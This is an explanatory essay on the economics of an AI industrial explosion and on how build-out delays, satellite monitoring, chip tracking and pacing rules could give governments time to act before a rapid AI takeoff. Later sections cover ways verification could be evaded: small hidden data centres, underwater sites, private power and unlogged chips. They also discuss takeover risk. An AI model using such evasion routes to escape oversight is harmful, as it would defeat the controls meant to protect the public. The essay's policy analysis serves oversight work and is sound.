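Metals are unlikely to slow the first few doublings much. Iron and aluminium are abundant. Copper is a tighter constraint. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would mean mining about as much again. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from 2% in 1900 to about 0.5%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that mining a tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much capital if the economy doubled, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. But mining is a small industry, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Poorer ores in general would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

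Oil is a tighter limit. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and the rest could not supply the energy for much more than one doubling of the capital stock. Natural gas would last for about three doublings and coal for longer, but burning that much of either would severely damage the climate.

An automated economy would therefore have to run mostly on electricity from other sources, which need more capital. At the costs expected for 2030, and ignoring construction lags, an economy running around the clock would grow at a rate of 0.45 with solar panels and batteries or 0.50 with nuclear power, compared with 0.79 with the present energy mix. The main estimate of a 1.2-year doubling time includes only part of this slowdown, since it lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70 for mining and energy together. For an economy that gave up fossil fuels, a doubling time closer to two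 years is more realistic, and Binder's later article makes the same point.

The model comes with the claim that no combination of resource limits and construction lags could bring growth down to ordinary rates. That seems right for those two constraints, but other pessimistic assumptions can bring growth much closer to ordinary rates. The table combines several of these assumptions, treating each as a proportional cut to growth. This is crude, but it shows the rough size of the effect.

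| Assumption added | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods around the clock, no lags | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| All electricity from solar panels and batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.26 | 2.6 years |
| Owners reinvest half of output | 0.13 | 5 years |
| New plants need twice the recorded capital | 0.07 | 11 years |
| One-year lag | 0.06 | 11 years |

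Growth of about 6% a year would be fast for a rich country but not explosive. These assumptions are unlikely to all hold for long, especially the high cost of computing. Still, the one-year doubling depends on several favourable conditions, and short construction lags are not the most important of them. When growth is already slow, a one-year lag reduces it very little.

### The objection from weak links

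Most economists expect far slower growth. Their main argument is that production needs many different tasks, and that the tasks machines can't do will hold back the rest. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these tasks weak links. For example, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

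Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at only 0.3. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Cognitive work accounts for roughly a third of costs. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, automating all of that work perfectly would raise output by only 18%. If the automated tasks made up 95% of costs, output would rise about 3.6-fold and then stop growing, unless people became better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include rewiring an old building and caring for a patient with dementia through the night.

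Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The two calculations differ because Jones and Tonetti's formula holds the amount of work on the remaining tasks constant. If 20 times as much of that work got done, their formula would give a 72-fold increase in output. However, moving workers takes time, especially when they need retraining, as an accountant would to become an electrician. Machines also do many tasks already, so if the 20 tasks include those, automation would free fewer workers to move.

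Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income is a sign that the model has stopped being realistic, but it does mean very rapid growth beforehand.)

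These forecasts depend on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". Their main estimate is that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

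### Replies and further objections

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, whereas firms would have strong reasons to concentrate on the few holding them back. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as a new kind of worker whose numbers can grow through investment. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

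Much of the dispute is about when robots will be able to do general manual work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects this around 2030, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and argues that Jones's slower scenario implies that robots won't reach this point until the 2040s or later. If the remaining bottlenecks are energy and materials, a formula based on scarce human labour no longer applies. Jones and Tonetti agree that full automation would lead to explosive growth. Output in their model would then depend only on capital, much as it does in the input-output calculation.

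Some tasks might need people permanently. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if the cost of automating even one essential physical task is infinite, people stay in work however much computing power becomes available. But it is hard to name a task in mining, construction or manufacturing that no machine could ever do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead proposes that the bottleneck is people's ability to check AI's work. Owners could check less and accept more risk, so this limit would depend partly on how cautious they were.

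The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) raises two older objections. One is that models of explosive growth need constant or increasing returns to capital, and that growth eventually slows if returns diminish even slightly. This is true, but the slowdown can be gradual enough to allow a decade of very fast growth. Suppose output rises by 9.5% for every 10% increase in capital. After capital has grown tenfold, it still grows about 89% as fast as at the start, before depreciation.

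The other objection is that people have to buy what the economy produces, so if owners spend all their income on building more capital, production will outrun consumption and profits will collapse. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double more than three times before demand fell short across the economy, as long as people who lose their jobs to machines have other income to spend. Governments might also add to demand by buying weapons, regardless of what households want.

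### Possible growth and likely growth

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. The input-output model starts when machines can do all the work of producing capital, and the tables don't indicate when that will be. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI was not yet close to doing all human cognitive work, and treated 2030 and 2050 as equally open possibilities.

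The model is better evidence about the effects of full automation. It shows that existing factories, mines and power plants produce enough to replace themselves within a few years, even after allowing for wear and construction time. Forecasts that AI will add a percentage point or less to growth therefore hold only if machines cannot do some essential work or people choose to limit them. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the large gains will be delayed for the first reason, because growth will speed up only when machines can do the vast majority of the "weak links", the essential tasks that limit output.

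The second possibility is harder to model. Binder thinks regulation could slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because the profits would be enormous and an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If the economy doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start could have about four times its rival's output. But the first doubling from today's industries takes four to five years. Until then, the new economy would still depend on existing power plants, ports and chip factories, most of which are in countries whose governments could restrict them.

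After a software-only takeoff, AI systems that surpassed every human researcher could design better robots within weeks. But the supply of human workers would still limit how fast factories could multiply until machines could mine, build and repair without people.

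## How much warning and time to act the delays give

Delays in building new factories and data centres give outsiders time to notice a project and respond. Warning time is the project's lead time minus the detection delay, which is how long outsiders take to notice the project. The intervention window is the warning time minus the time a government or company needs to decide and act.

Suppose a company starts an 18-month project, a government notices it in month 4, and the government's response takes 12 months. The warning time is 14 months and the intervention window is two months. If the government noticed in month 7, its response would come a month too late. If it noticed in month 4 but could respond in three months because it had agreed on rules in advance, the window would be 11 months.

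The table applies the same assumptions to four real projects, counting from the first work on the site.

| Project | First work to first use | Intervention window |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus 1 | 4 months | None, response 12 months late |
| OpenAI's Abilene campus | 16 months | None, response just in time |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | About 43 months | About 27 months |
| Meta's Hyperion | 48 months (expected) | 32 months |

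A late response can still have some effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI had permits for only 15 of the 35 gas turbines photographed at Colossus 1 in March 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October 2025 showed 12. However, the chips had been running since September 2024. A government can shut down a running data centre, but by then the owner may have finished training a model there and copied it elsewhere.

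How quickly governments respond depends partly on how much evidence they wait for. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to harm, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Preparation makes the dilemma less severe because a government with a tested plan can wait longer with less risk before using it.

### Which signs appear first

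The table gives rough times based on the lead times along the supply chain.

| Sign | Time before the chips run | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of a new fab | Three to five years before full output | Anyone with satellite images |
| Orders for gas turbines and large transformers | Up to four years or more | Manufacturers |
| Orders for chipmaking tools | More than two years | Toolmakers and export officials |
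| Permit applications for a data centre | About two years | Local governments, which often publish them |
| Cleared land and new buildings | Usually one to two years | Anyone with satellite images |
| Cooling equipment on site | A few months | Anyone with detailed satellite images |
| Power use | None | The utility |

The earliest signs reveal the least about what the equipment is for. A new lithography machine might print phone chips, and most gas turbines go to ordinary utilities. By the time an observer can identify a particular AI data centre, much of the lead time has passed.

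A satellite image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards at the site of the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. Nothing in the image identified the site as a data centre, so the detection delay includes the time needed to work out what is being built.

Observers can also use satellite images to correct a company's own dates. Khazna first said Ajman would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations. By then, Khazna expected to complete the first phase in December 2026. An observer who relied on the original announcement would have underestimated the warning time by more than a year.

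### What outsiders find and miss

Epoch AI identifies AI data centres mainly by their large cooling units, rows of backup generators and substations, which are visible from above. In November 2025 its database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the rest is missing because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, not because it is hard to find.

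Epoch AI's researchers find some sites by chance. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Once they have found a site, they can usually estimate its size well, and about 80% of their power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Mistakes happen when they misidentify equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

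Epoch AI probably misses many data centres below 100 megawatts, and it often can't tell which company uses a site. The Federation of American Scientists says satellite images are much better for following construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one. Ordinary images can't show the chips inside.

Governments could find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may fail below that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. There must be more now, but probably still few enough for inspectors to visit the suspicious ones. Inspectors could also use infrared images and data centre equipment suppliers' records, as *Verifying International Agreements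 on AI* (2025) recommends.

A large data centre's power use is hard to hide from a grid operator, but a determined government could generate the power itself, perhaps with a reactor like those that drive aircraft carriers. Some people have suggested that governments might also hide data centres under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously studied whether outsiders could detect them, and that it was unclear whether they could be large enough to train leading models.

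Sales records provide a separate check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Therefore, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

Hidden 10-megawatt sites would be little help to a leading developer today, because each would hold about 0.6% of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. If that requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a job that needs 100 megawatts today would need less than 10 after just over two years, even on the same chips. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of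 an agreement do.

### A takeoff on hardware already ordered

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that takeoff would last 18 months at full speed. Takeoff here runs from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A project started after that point could finish in time to contribute much only if it were built as fast as Colossus. A data centre built at Abilene's pace would not open its first building until month 16, and newly ordered chipmaking tools and gas power plants would come too late.

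The stock of chips would still grow during the takeoff. At 2.6-fold a year, it would roughly quadruple in 18 months, so about three quarters of the computing power in use at the end would be new. But nearly all the buildings and factory capacity used to house and make the chips would have been decided on before the takeoff began. A government could therefore look at sites already under construction and estimate fairly well how much computing power a takeoff could use, but it could not tell from them when the takeoff was about to start.

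Evidence that a takeoff had started would have to come from inside the labs, and it might be ambiguous. Burtsev shows that AI progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Suppose each improvement leads to another 1.2 times as large, and each round takes six months. The extra progress would take at least 23 months to double, so observers could easily mistake it for ordinary progress. To tell the difference, they would have to measure how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

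In Gan's version of the 18-month takeoff, AI covers the first half of the distance in 15 months and the second half in three. A government that noticed in month 4 and took 12 months to respond would act in month 16. By Gan's formulas, about a third of the total danger would have passed by then, and the rest would come in the next two months.

### Gan's model of pacing

Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast AI capabilities advance. Gan models a lab that at first uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Its computing power doubles every six months. The monthly hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe becomes likely, is

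hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger one. S is accumulated safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard.

A lab that slows down therefore takes the same steps but spends more time with dangerous models in use. In most cases, a slowdown reduces the total risk only if safety researchers make good use of the extra time.

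Gan asks whether a regulator can limit the hazard to just under 5% a month across three leading companies without delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months. The limit on delay is 12 months because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

Without safety research, the danger of having the final model in use at the end of the takeoff would be 57 times the limit. Safety research would have to halve that danger 5.8 times to reach the limit. Each halving would take 2.9 months even with all the lab's computing power, so the research would take 17.2 months. The two promises allow at most 30 months, the original 18 plus 12, so keeping both is impossible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

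Gan then describes a plan that would keep both promises. The lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original path of capability research with 12.5% of that power instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety research.

| | Full speed | Safety first, research 69% as productive as assumed | Cheapest safe plan, research as productive as assumed |
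|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on safety alone | None | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 8% | 8% |
| Value of customer services lost over five years | None | 13% | 4.1% |

The plan in the middle column leaves customers with no service for 30 months, which no company would accept voluntarily. It also depends on how fast computing power grows. If computing power grew 2.6-fold a year instead of fourfold, capability research would need 19% of it after the first year, leaving less for safety.

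In this model, acting early helps more than acting late. A pause that starts after month 15.9 adds more danger than it removes, assuming the lab keeps safety research at its usual share during the pause and then resumes the same path. Switching the research chips to safety work moves that cutoff only to month 16.7. A response in month 16 would therefore come at about the point when pausing stops helping.

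These results are better for comparing rules than for predicting risk. The 75% risk estimate is the AI Futures Project's judgement, while surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan give medians of 5% to 10%. A lower estimate would not change the 57% and 69% thresholds, because Gan lowers the hazard limit in proportion. The weakest assumption is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in these terms. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that careful regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

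### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Chips ordered years earlier keep arriving during a research pause, so the lab restarts with much more computing power than it had when it stopped. Gan's formulas give the delay from a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff, if the lab then returns to its usual research share.

| Growth of computing power during the pause | Delay to the end of takeoff |
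|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 2.6-fold | About 6.5 months |
| 4-fold | About 5 months |

In the last case, takeoff lasts only 11 months once research resumes. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends.

Gan's model gives a less pessimistic result. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the lab would later spend less time with its most dangerous models in use. A pause after month 12.8 would raise the chance of catastrophe. The model assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the monthly danger of taking new steps. If the danger more than doubles, the benefit of pausing at the start could disappear.

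A regulator could prevent a rapid catch-up by limiting research computing after the pause, as in Gan's safety-first plan. It could also halt chip production, which would cut deliveries within months. But builders would keep finishing data centres and power plants, and the lab could quickly fill the data centres once chips were available again.

### How slowly chip safeguards spread

Capital turnover also slows the spread of safeguards. Governments could require every new AI chip to carry a verification feature, such as a secure record of what the chip has computed. The feature is an embodied technology, so it spreads only as owners install new chips. The table applies the turnover formula with δ = 0.2.

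| Growth of the stock | Computing capacity with the feature after one year |
|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 75% |
| 2.6-fold | 69% |
| None | 18% |

A policy that slows the growth of computing power therefore also slows the spread of the safeguard. If the supply of new chips stopped, the safeguard would not spread, and half the old stock would still be running after 3.5 years.

Even 75% coverage could leave enough unverified chips to break an agreement, because that depends on the number of such chips, not their share of the world total. After one year, 82% of the old capacity remains in use, however many new chips arrive. The world may have about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If every new chip had the feature from then on, about 33 million H100-equivalents without it would still be running a year later, twice the world's total at the end of 2025. Chipmakers would also need time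 to design the feature before that year could begin.

Safeguards outside the chip can spread faster. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tamper-proof cameras, resident inspectors, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. These methods could be used in existing data centres, though whether they would work for every older chip is an open question. If they failed, inspectors could cut the power and check that the chips stayed off.

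### Where each policy acts

Export controls on chipmaking tools take two years or more to reduce the number of chips in use, while controls on finished chips work within months. Neither removes chips a rival already has. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking every new chip is feasible, because so few companies make advanced processors, memory and lithography machines. They also think nobody could currently build a secret fab capable of making leading AI chips.

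Export controls can give the country that imposes them more time to slow down, though they do nothing to slow a takeoff there. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this lead gives it room to pace development.

Site reporting shortens the detection delay. If developers had to register large data centres before starting work, the government's window in the opening example would grow from two months to six. Registration would not reveal what the chips were used for, and a developer with something to hide would not register.

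Rules on how labs use their models can take effect without any new hardware. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government could impose such rules with little setup time. The options are a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a nine-month wait before labs may use a new model for AI research, and a limit on each company's monthly risk.

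Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a shorter wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause but proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

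*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of such waits, including a 14-day version that Anthropic has agreed to try.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's rule would apply only to much stronger models.

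A wait that recurs with each generation of AI delays takeoff by more than its own length. In Burtsev's model, adding two to three months to a six-month development cycle would cut the maximum rate of self-amplification by a quarter to a third. By contrast, Lifland estimates that delaying a single large training run by six weeks, while research continues, would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

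A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would be valuable to a government that had only two months to act, but it is short compared with a response that takes 12 months. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stronger measure, limiting capability research to 15% of a company's computing power. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but they think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover.

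### Enforcement and rivals

Rules on model use are quick to impose but hard for outsiders to check. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban on self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear definition, a company could not know what was illegal. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) makes a similar complaint about pacing in general, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

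Larsen and Dean suggest that companies log and classify every job on their chips, then publish the totals after an independent audit. A dishonest company could leave some chips out of the log. Sales records, site inspections and power measurements would help an auditor detect this, because the logged hours should match the number of chips the company owns. Monitoring hardware therefore also helps enforce rules about software.

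Foreign rivals are a harder problem because a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up most of the leading country's advantage, which the AI Futures Project estimates at four to eight months. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

The nine-to-one American advantage in computing power that Parrack describes is also less secure than it sounds. Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its chips while American companies keep competing. If nine companies split the American computing power equally, each would have only as much as China's combined effort. The national advantage itself would shrink if export controls failed.

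Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so it would probably require an international agreement. That agreement would have to stay enforceable even as better algorithms made smaller and smaller hidden sites dangerous.
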